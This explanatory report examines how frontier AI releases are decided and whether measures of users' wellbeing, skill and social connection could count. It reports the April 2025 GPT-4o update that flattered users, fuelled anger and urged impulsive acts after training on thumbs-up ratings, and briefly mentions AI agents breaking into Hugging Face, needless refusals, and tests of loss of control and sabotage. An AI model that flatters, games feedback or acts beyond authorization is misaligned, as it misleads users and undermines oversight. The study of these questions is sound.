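# Using measures of wellbeing, skill and social connection in decisions to release frontier AI models

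## How frontier AI releases are decided, and what welfare and wellbeing mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The release decision is the developer's choice to offer the model to the public, offer it with limits, delay it or, if it is already available, withdraw it. Developers base this decision mainly on tests of what the model can do and how dangerous those abilities could be.

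After a release, millions of people may use the model to study, write, plan and talk. Some will learn faster or feel less alone, but others may stop learning or see less of their friends. Researchers have long measured outcomes like these as part of wellbeing, meaning how well people's lives are going, and such evidence could in principle count in release decisions too. To see where it might fit, readers need to know how those decisions are made now, and why wellbeing differs from economic output and even from what economists call welfare.

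### The steps of a release decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve developers that have published policies for severe risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, such policies have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The policies differ in detail but follow much the same order of steps. OpenAI's version is the easiest to follow, because in September 2026 the company described the release of its model GPT-6 Astra while the release was under way.

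Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests on every model the policy covers. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to see the most that an attacker could get out of it. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can ask for slower and deeper checks by outside experts. Astra's worrying results were in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown.

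The panel then compares the results with thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that call for extra protection. One such ability is giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI has two levels. "High" means a model significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means it could open an unprecedented new route. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for cybersecurity.

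A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards before release, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to build and test its safeguards. In one set of tests that tried to trick the model into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. No safeguard is perfect, so someone also has to judge the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this a separate step, in which the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model and what other public models can already do.

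Company leaders then decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, they accept or reject the advisory group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

After approving a model, a developer can release it in stages, starting with a small group and widening access as evidence comes in. The stages can be short. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying customers "in the coming days". Only its most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers for longer.

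The last step is monitoring the model after release. OpenAI runs automated checks on Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. Google DeepMind uses what it learns after release in its later assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, outlines a process that runs from research through internal and external use to incident response.

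These rules are still changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer can also delay a release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that its safety and security measures could keep pace.

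### The harms that thresholds cover

The thresholds mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to speed up its own improvement. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with bad goals, and the automation of research. Google DeepMind has a similar list and adds harmful manipulation, by which it means the misuse of a very persuasive model in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

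The threshold for harm is deliberately high. OpenAI counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Both companies address lesser harms through usage rules and separate research.

OpenAI gives five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. To see whether a slow effect on ordinary users could meet them, suppose that a popular model leaves many students a little worse at writing because it does the writing for them. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill or the failure to form one because a tool does the work.

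The harm has to be plausible, and this one is. It also has to be severe, which this one might be. No single student suffers anything grave, but a loss worth $300 to each of a billion users would total $300 billion, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm. The harm also has to be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it with older tools. That is doubtful here, since students had ways to avoid writing their own essays long before chatbots.

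The other two criteria are harder to meet. OpenAI wants a capability test that closely tracks the harm. But a model uses the same ability to write a good essay whether a student learns from it or just hands it in, so testing the model alone cannot show which will happen. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Deskilling builds up over months or years, during which a school can change its assignments or a developer can change its product.

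That last requirement is reasonable because a sudden or permanent disaster can only be prevented before release, while a slow harm leaves time for correction. But people have to measure a slow harm before they can correct it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and wrote that it would keep studying its models' effects on emotional wellbeing outside the framework. That research may well be useful, but it has no threshold that could delay a release.

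OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra launched, makes seven headline points about hacking, resistance to misuse, alignment (whether the model stays within the limits people set for it) and monitoring. The point closest to users' welfare is a finding that Astra answers high-risk requests more safely and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. This finding is about the model's answers, and none of the seven points reports a measure of how users fare after months of reading them.

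### Output, economic welfare and wellbeing

The best-known measure of how a country is doing is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services the country produces in a year. GDP uses prices to measure value, so it captures economic activity well but misses much else. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that GDP leaves out volunteering and unpaid care for children or elderly relatives. Cleaner air and better health often don't show up either. A road accident can even raise GDP, because somebody pays for the repairs.

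Simon Kuznets, one of the economists who designed national income accounting, wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". *Counting What Counts* (2026) opens its case with this warning. The report is by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General appointed to recommend measures to use alongside GDP. The group would keep GDP, and it credits growth with helping to pay for schools and health systems. But it calls judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "myopic", since AI might bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time.

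GDP uses price as a stand-in for value, so a conversation with a free chatbot adds nothing to it, however useful the conversation was. GDP does count related spending, such as the subscriptions that other people pay. International rules for national accounts are adapting to digital services, but the High-Level Expert Group still expects much of their value to stay outside headline GDP.

One person's case helps to keep the ideas apart. Imagine a woman who is taking an evening course in bookkeeping and uses a free AI tutor for a year. (The numbers here are invented.)

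Her use of the tutor adds nothing to GDP and could even reduce it. If she used to pay a human tutor $500 a year and now does not, GDP falls by that $500, at least until she spends the money on something else.

Economic welfare is what people gain from goods and services, as opposed to what they spend on them. Economists often measure it as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product above what they pay for it. Suppose the student would want at least $40 a month to give up the tutor. That sum is her willingness to accept, and it comes to $480 over a year. Since she pays nothing for the tutor, the whole $480 is surplus. A measure of spending would count the same year of tutoring as zero, while GDP-B, a proposed extension of GDP, aims to count the $480.

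Whether she is better off is the question about wellbeing, and the answer partly depends on what makes a life go well. One view is based on people's own reports, so it matters whether she reports feeling calmer and more satisfied. Another is based on whether people get what they prefer, and she clearly prefers to have the tutor. A third is based on what people are able to do and be, which here includes whether she can keep a set of books without help.

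Suppose she has one of two tutors. The first makes her attempt each exercise before correcting her, and the second gives her the solution whenever she asks. GDP is the same in both cases. Her $480 might also be the same, or higher for the second tutor because it saves her whole evenings. But her skill probably grows with the first tutor and may never form with the second. Her relationships could improve if she spends the hours she saves with friends, or weaken if she stops going to her study group because she no longer needs it.

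An economist might reply that she is the best judge of her own interests, and that she would put a lower price on the second tutor if she cared about learning. That is fair as long as she can tell whether she is learning. But she could easily fail to notice that she isn't, because she keeps getting the exercises right, and she may only find out in the exam.

### How to tell whether AI caused a change

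Suppose a survey of her whole college finds that students who use the tutor score five points higher in the exam than those who do not. This shows a correlation between using the tutor and scoring higher, but not causation, which would mean that the tutor raised the scores. The tutor may have helped, or keen students who would have done well anyway may have been more likely to try it. Conversely, if struggling students are the ones who look for help, that could make a good tutor look useless. Studies of mood have the same problem, because heavy chatbot use might be a cause of loneliness or a result of it.

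Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide which students get the tutor. Keen and struggling students are then split about evenly between the two groups, as are students who differ in ways nobody recorded. If the groups are large and their scores differ at the end, the tutor is the most likely reason.

Whether a two-point difference on an exam is large depends on how widely the scores spread, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the average score is 70 and the SD is 10, about two thirds of students score between 60 and 80, assuming a typical bell-shaped spread. A gain of two points is then 0.2 SD, enough to move a student from the exact middle of the class past about 8 in every 100 classmates. Using SDs also lets researchers compare effects on an exam and a loneliness questionnaire on the same scale, but it doesn't establish which of the two matters more.

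Some chance variation always remains, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well. If a researcher repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose the tutor group scores two points higher. With 100 students in each group, the interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.8, so the tutor might do slight harm, have no effect or help a good deal. With 1,600 in each group, sixteen times as many, the interval is a quarter as wide, from about 1.3 to 2.7.

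That arithmetic matters for AI because a slow effect on an ordinary user is likely to be small. A small effect can still add up to a large total across hundreds of millions of people. But only a large study will detect it, and an effect on skill also takes time to appear. Early testers may not help much either. Astra's small group was there to try out advanced cybersecurity work, and security specialists are a poor guide to how evening students will fare.

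Which release decisions a measure of wellbeing could change depends partly on when its results arrive. If a trial of AI tutoring had started on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, and run for one college term, the exam results would have come in around December. By then paying customers would have had the model for about three months, so the results could not have changed the launch. They could still have led OpenAI to change how the model behaves with students, or to restrict a feature. They could also have counted in the decision on a later model, if that model was similar enough for them to apply.

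## Where wellbeing evidence enters release decisions now

The people who decide on releases already see some evidence related to wellbeing. OpenAI and Anthropic both test how a new model answers users in distress, and OpenAI also tests whether the model encourages people to depend on it emotionally. But these tests measure what the model writes, not whether real users have become lonelier or worse at their work.

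OpenAI withdrew a bad update in April 2025, and this is probably the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a model for reasons connected with wellbeing. OpenAI added several of its tests after that update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, staff could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Some of this was merely annoying flattery, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes the model validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

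OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter users. The update combined several changes that were supposed to help, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. These changes could together produce flattery because of how OpenAI trains an update. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. One signal may reward correct answers, another safe ones, and another the answers that users like. The model's character depends on how much weight each signal gets.

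The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also like responses that agree with them. Each of the update's changes had looked good when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI's early conclusion was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

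Before launch, most of the evidence favoured release. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got it seemed to like it.

The safety tests, which could block a launch, found no problem either. They mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, along with its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. No launch test covered sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

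The only warning came from expert testers, who talk with each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some felt that the model was slightly off, but they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good numbers than to the testers' vague unease and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

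An A/B test is a randomized experiment, so OpenAI had good evidence about the new version's effects. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. These show whether people like a model, and the evening student from the last section might well have liked the tutor that did her exercises for her. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by those ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter could pass the test by flattering.

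Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began withdrawing the new version and restoring the previous one, which took about 24 hours. A developer can do this while it runs the model on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

OpenAI acted on early usage, user feedback and the judgment of its staff. Its account includes no survey of users' moods and no estimate of how many people followed bad advice. The case shows that a company can reverse a release out of concern for users' wellbeing without measuring it.

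Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

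The first of these promises matters most here, because under it the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI did not say how strong the unease would have to be, or how it would weigh one tester's concern against many users' satisfaction. It did give a good reason for taking the problem more seriously, which was that it saw more people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

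### What developers test today

OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered how models respond to talk of suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains the scoring. A second AI model checks whether each answer breaks the company's rules, for example those on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The score is the share of answers that break no rules.

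OpenAI had made the tests harder by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes long conversations with simulated users, who react to Astra's replies and try to draw it into bad answers. The conversations are long because some problems only appear after many exchanges. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

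OpenAI runs separate tests for users under 18, covering six categories, one of which is emotional reliance. With these users, Astra should avoid romantic roleplay and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, it should encourage them to turn to a parent, a teacher or someone else they trust. Astra scored better than its predecessor in all six categories. OpenAI warns that the test cases are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not measure how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

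Later that month OpenAI added a broader test, MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Most tests in this area had focused on emergencies, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026), but this one also covers everyday matters such as stress or a difficult relationship. It appeared two weeks later in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), and again at the end of October in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). Once such a test exists, a developer can evidently add it to its routine quite quickly.

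OpenAI gives neither sycophancy nor skill a heading in the parts of the Astra card on model safety, health and alignment. The company promised to test for sycophancy after the GPT-4o affair, and it may well do so without publishing the results. It made no similar promise about skill in the documents on that affair, and testing the model's answers would be a poor way to measure what users learn.

OpenAI has the power to hold a model back, but its published mental health results don't show whether a bad score would stop a release. It writes that it runs many of its safety tests on the model without extra safeguards, to make sure the model's behaviour meets its "safety bar". It gives no figure for that bar where it reports the mental health results, so readers can tell that Astra scored higher than the model before it but not what score would have been too low.

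OpenAI is more explicit about hacking and loss of control. It required Astra to pass what it calls "blocking" tests of alignment before allowing wide use of the model inside the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's skill at hacking as reasons for concern. These documents don't show any finding about loneliness or dependence having a similar effect.

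Anthropic also includes user wellbeing in its standard safety tests. Its mental health tests cover how a model handles suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The company has also worked on sycophancy, which it describes as one of two main concerns for users' wellbeing, along with suicide and self-harm.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 even though it found that they had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site. Results for a later model, Mythos 5.1, were mixed, and Anthropic again reported that instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 comparable to the previous Opus model on user wellbeing, so there was less to fix.

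Changing the instructions is sensible if it works, because it takes far less time than retraining the model. But the system prompt on claude.ai does not protect people who use the same model through another company's app. It is also uncertain how much such measures help in general. In August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce found that chatbots were not generally safer than the same models without the added layers, except for the banners pointing to sources of help.

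Anthropic is also paying for better tests, through a $5 million programme of grants for independent research into how AI affects users. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies the programme, asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures, just like harmful answers, because a model that refuses to engage with anyone who sounds sad also fails those users. The guidance covers what makes a test reliable, but not what a developer should do when a model fails one.

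Google DeepMind's closest formal check on wellbeing is its threshold for harmful manipulation, which can count against a release. But the threshold is for misuse, so it would not cover someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company.

OpenAI's newest documents have the same gap. In its formal assessment of severe risks, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers only the same three dangers as before. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects studied by the outside assessors who now work inside the company.

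### What the law requires

Governments could fill this gap, and some laws partly do. The broadest, the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include large-scale harm to public health or to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

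A risk can enter the code's assessment by two routes. Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) listed the same four in May, in a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the new legal requirements. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework the year before, and European rules seem to have brought a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, back into its formal documents.

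The developer lists any other risks its model might pose and decides which are systemic. The code gives public mental health as one example to consider. If the developer decides that a risk to mental health is systemic, it has to set in advance how much of that risk it will accept, and it should not release the model until the risk is within that limit. This is the nearest thing in current rules to a wellbeing test that could stop a release, but it applies only if the developer classes the risk as systemic.

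A developer could reasonably argue for leaving it off. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and flattery is not an advanced ability. GPT-4o flattered users in 2025, and much weaker chatbots can encourage dependence. An argument for including it is that the Act also refers to a model's reach, and a small effect on hundreds of millions of people may matter a great deal to public health. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. To do that over a slow effect on mood, it would probably need strong evidence that few studies could yet supply.

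The EU's Digital Services Act addresses wellbeing more directly but covers fewer AI products. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess several kinds of risk every year, including serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess these risks before launching any feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't clearly fit either category, though a web search function inside it may count as a search engine.

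This duty has already led a company to withdraw a feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching and liking videos, in France and Spain. The European Commission opened an investigation because TikTok had not assessed the risks first and because the Commission was worried that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU. The Commission could act because TikTok had skipped the assessment, without having to prove that anyone's mental health had suffered, which is much harder to show.

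California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, which includes referring people to a crisis service. They must make it clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break.

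From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will provide some of the first regular public figures on distress among chatbot users, but they will be hard to interpret because a rising number could mean either that more users are in distress or that chatbots have become better at detecting it. The law does not require a test before release. People harmed because an operator broke the rules can sue for damages, and a court can order the operator to comply.

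The American laws written specifically for frontier models have less to do with wellbeing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to report on each new model when they release it, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The lost writing skill imagined in the last section would not count, even though it would be worth far more than $1 billion, because it is not damage to property and no single incident would have caused it.

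New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. Large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, so an audit would help with wellbeing only if the framework addressed it.

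New federal legislation might not change this much. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its main measures are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures specifically addresses users' wellbeing or skills. A compulsory risk assessment could cover them, but only if lawmakers put them on the list of risks.

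The table brings together the checks that exist now. None of them measures what happens to users' skills.

| Who | What they check | When | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety tests | Answers on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance | Before release | Can hold a model back, but gives no failing score |
| OpenAI, behaviour review | Sycophancy and other problems of behaviour | Before ChatGPT updates | Has promised to block a launch, even on testers' impressions |
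| Anthropic | Answers on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | Before release | Can hold a model back; in June 2026 it changed the system prompt instead |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Before release, with later updates | Can hold a model back if the remaining risk is too high |
| European Commission, AI Act | Systemic risks, which may include public mental health | Before and after release | Can fine a developer and ask it to withdraw a model |
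| European Commission, Digital Services Act | Whether large platforms assess risks to mental wellbeing | Every year and before major new features | Can investigate and fine; TikTok withdrew a feature |
| California courts, SB 243 | Suicide procedures, AI notices and protections for minors | After release | Can order an operator to stop breaking the law |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier laws | Plans for catastrophic risks, and safety incidents | Around release and after incidents | Mainly fines |

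## Choosing which aspects of life to measure

No single question or test captures how well someone's life is going, so a developer that wants to know whether a model is good for people has to pick a few indicators, such as how satisfied users are or how often they feel lonely. The choice can change the conclusion, because a model may improve one indicator and worsen another. Which indicators to pick depends on which of the three views of wellbeing from the first section one takes.

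### Three accounts of wellbeing

Economists mostly work with preferences, which they measure by what people choose, what they pay and what they would accept to give something up. This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide what is good for anyone else. But people sometimes choose out of habit or without knowing what they are getting, like a student who doesn't realize that her tutor is teaching her nothing. Defenders often reply that only informed preferences count, meaning what people would want if they knew the facts and thought clearly. That is more convincing, but a company can't determine informed preferences from its usage logs.

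Other people hold that wellbeing is a matter of experience and should be measured by asking people about their own. Some questions are about mood, such as whether a person felt worried or lonely yesterday. Others ask for a judgment, and the best known is life satisfaction, a rating of one's life as a whole from 0 to 10. The two kinds of answers can differ. For example, someone training for a marathon may be sore and tired most days but still very satisfied with life.

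People's ratings of their own lives are hard to compare over time because their standards change. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, describes American research that found life satisfaction staying flat over time, even though people looking back consistently judge that their lives have improved. One explanation is that a rating of 7 today represents a better life than a 7 did in the past. Standards can presumably fall as well, so someone who gets used to having few friends may stop wanting more.

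The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the third account, on which wellbeing depends on capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but the person who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health and affiliation, which includes living with others and caring about them. Sen preferred to leave such lists to public debate.

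Capabilities are hard to observe because they include options that people never use, so researchers often measure what people do instead. Fleurbaey describes another workaround, using the average outcome among people from similar backgrounds as a sign of the opportunities each of them had. Skills are easier to observe because a test that people take without AI directly measures what they can do without it.

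An invented case shows how much these accounts can differ. A man moves to a new city and starts talking to a chatbot for two hours most evenings. He loves it, and would want at least $300 a month to give it up. His life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7, and he rarely feels lonely. Before he had the chatbot, he saw friends twice a week, and now he sees them about once a month.

He is better off by at least $3,600 a year, judged by his preferences. This is less clear if he also says he would like to use the chatbot less, because his two preferences then conflict and somebody has to decide which one counts. He is also better off judged by his experience, at least for now, but his answers don't show how he would feel if the company changed the chatbot or shut it down.

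If we judge by his capabilities, whether he is worse off depends on why he sees his friends less. If they would still be glad to see him, he still has the option and is using it less often. But if they have stopped calling, or he has lost the confidence to meet people, he can no longer do something he used to do. His behaviour, his life satisfaction and the payment he would want for giving up the chatbot are the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask something else, such as whether he has anyone to count on if he gets into trouble.

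A developer would be too quick to count him as a success based only on his choices and satisfaction, or as a victim based only on his time with friends. It seems safer to use at least one indicator from each account of wellbeing, since agreement between them would be fairly strong evidence and disagreement would show where to look harder.

### Indicators that already exist

Developers can use existing measures from governments and researchers, who have spent decades looking for ways to track progress beyond GDP. Many of their survey questions would work just as well with AI users.

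Much of the current work goes back to a 2009 report by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, who led a commission set up by the French president Nicolas Sarkozy. They wanted statisticians to put less weight on production and more on people's wellbeing. *Beyond GDP* (Alkire, Evans and Foster, 2025) lists the eight dimensions of quality of life named in the report: health, education, living standards, work and other activities, political voice, relationships, the environment and security. The commission left open how to add these up and asked statistical offices to collect enough information for others to build several different indexes.

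The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, built a similar framework, whose dimensions include health, social connections, civic engagement, safety and work-life balance, and has started to apply it to digital technology. *How do people experience new technologies and generative AI?* (2025) reports a poll of 14,611 people in 14 countries, which the OECD ran with the technology company Cisco. Among respondents, 39% said technology had strengthened their closest relationships, and more than three quarters of those under 35 rated generative AI as useful.

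The poll is a good guide to what people believe about technology, but it does not reliably show which indicators AI affects. Its question about relationships covered digital tools in general, and people cannot easily tell how their friendships would have gone without those tools.

The newest list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which proposed 31 indicators to the United Nations in May 2026. Five concern peace, human rights and the planet, 14 concern people's current wellbeing, six concern inequality and exclusion, and six concern whether a country can sustain its wellbeing. The group looked for indicators that are easy to understand, follow agreed international methods, and already cover much of the world's population. It took nearly half of the 31 from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015.

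Most of the list is of no use in deciding whether to release a model. AI could eventually affect the homicide rate or the quality of drinking water, but nobody could trace such a change to one model. Four of the indicators are more promising:

- life satisfaction
- the share of people who felt lonely "a lot of the day yesterday"
- the share of young people and adults with information technology skills
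- the share of people who say that most people can be trusted

The data behind these measures are uneven. The polling company Gallup asks about life satisfaction and loneliness every year in more than 140 countries. Only about half of countries have data on technology skills. The World Values Survey, which supplies the figures on trust, covers 56% of countries. As of early 2026, its latest results were from 2022.

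The expert group admits some gaps that matter a good deal for AI. It writes that its skills indicator does not fully capture who gains and who is at risk from digital technology, that the list does not fully cover mental health, and that social cohesion is more than the absence of loneliness. Another weakness is that the skills indicator relies on people reporting which tasks they have recently done on a computer, such as using a formula in a spreadsheet. People may still say yes if an AI system wrote the formula.

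Governments are now discussing what to do with the list. Their talks opened in May 2026, led by Spain and Guyana, and received more than 160 submissions over the summer. According to the United Nations (2026), the talks resumed on November 10, led by Spain and Malaysia, and are heading towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. A paper from September describes an emerging approach that uses a limited set of comparable indicators, which each country can adapt. Participants still disagree on whether to add headline numbers, with some wanting none, some wanting a few, and others wanting a single index.

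The expert group also could not agree on whether to combine its measures into a single index. George Gray Molina of the UN's development agency said some people had hoped for one, and suggested that it could evolve later, according to the research institute IISD. For now, a developer can use individual questions from the UN list, but there is no agreed way to combine the answers.

### One number, a few or many

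The argument at the UN would come up inside any company that tried to use these measures. Suppose a trial finds that a new model helps students work faster, leaves their life satisfaction unchanged and makes a few of them lonelier. The company could show its leaders all the results in a dashboard, choose a few headline figures, or combine everything into a single index.

A dashboard keeps bad results visible, but it doesn't show whether things are better or worse overall. Alkire and colleagues point out that it also usually can't show whether the same person is losing out in several ways. If 10% of users become lonelier and 10% become worse at their jobs, that could mean 20% of users with one problem each or 10% with both. Alkire and colleagues favour measures that count how many minimum standards each person falls short of. A developer could do this fairly easily if it asked the same users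 all its questions.

Fleurbaey argues that a dashboard still depends on weights but hides them. Suppose a release committee approves a model that saves students three hours a week and makes an extra 1% of them lonely, then rejects one that saves the same time but makes an extra 2% lonely. If the committee is consistent, it has given loneliness a weight relative to time, because the most extra loneliness it will accept for those three hours is somewhere between 1% and 2% of students, but it never had to state or defend that weight.

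Britain already compromises by publishing a few headline figures. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gives seven figures every quarter, drawn from a set of 59 that the office updates once a year. In September GDP per head was up, and fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. But over those five years people's ratings of their own health had fallen, and the share of young people not in work, education or training had risen. The share of people who trusted the government was still about one in four.

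Seven figures are few enough to remember, and they can still show a country improving in some ways while declining in others. But whoever picks the seven decides which changes people are most likely to notice. Loneliness is on the British dashboard but isn't a headline figure, so a rise in loneliness would get much less attention than a fall in GDP.

Supporters of a single index say that anything more complicated will fail to compete with GDP. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the UN report and found that several writers agreed, while others warned that reducing wellbeing to one figure defeats the purpose of going beyond GDP. Many such indexes have been proposed. The World Economic Forum (2026) published a proposal for "gross national sustainable development", which would combine an improved GDP with an index of living standards. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe a European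 index that scores each country by its rank among all EU results from 2011 to 2022.

Every such index needs weights, and the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP finds a problem with each way of choosing them. Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, but those patterns don't show what matters. Equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index has long used, are simple but arbitrary. Experts or members of the public can debate the weights openly, though the result depends on who takes part and how the organizers put the question. The remaining option, basing the weights on what people themselves value, is attractive in principle, but those values are difficult to measure.

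One method of this last kind, called equivalent income, takes a person's income and subtracts the amount they would give up to have everything else in their life at a normal level. Suppose an AI tool helps a freelancer raise her income from $36,000 to $40,000, but she works alone with it and loses her social life. If people like her would give up 20% of their income to keep a normal social life, her equivalent income falls to $32,000, and the tool has made her worse off. If they would give up only 5%, it rises to $38,000, and she is better off. The result changes at 10%, so a fairly small error in estimating this percentage could reverse it.

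Weights between people matter as well. The formula that Fleurbaey gives for adding up wellbeing across a population is

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ))

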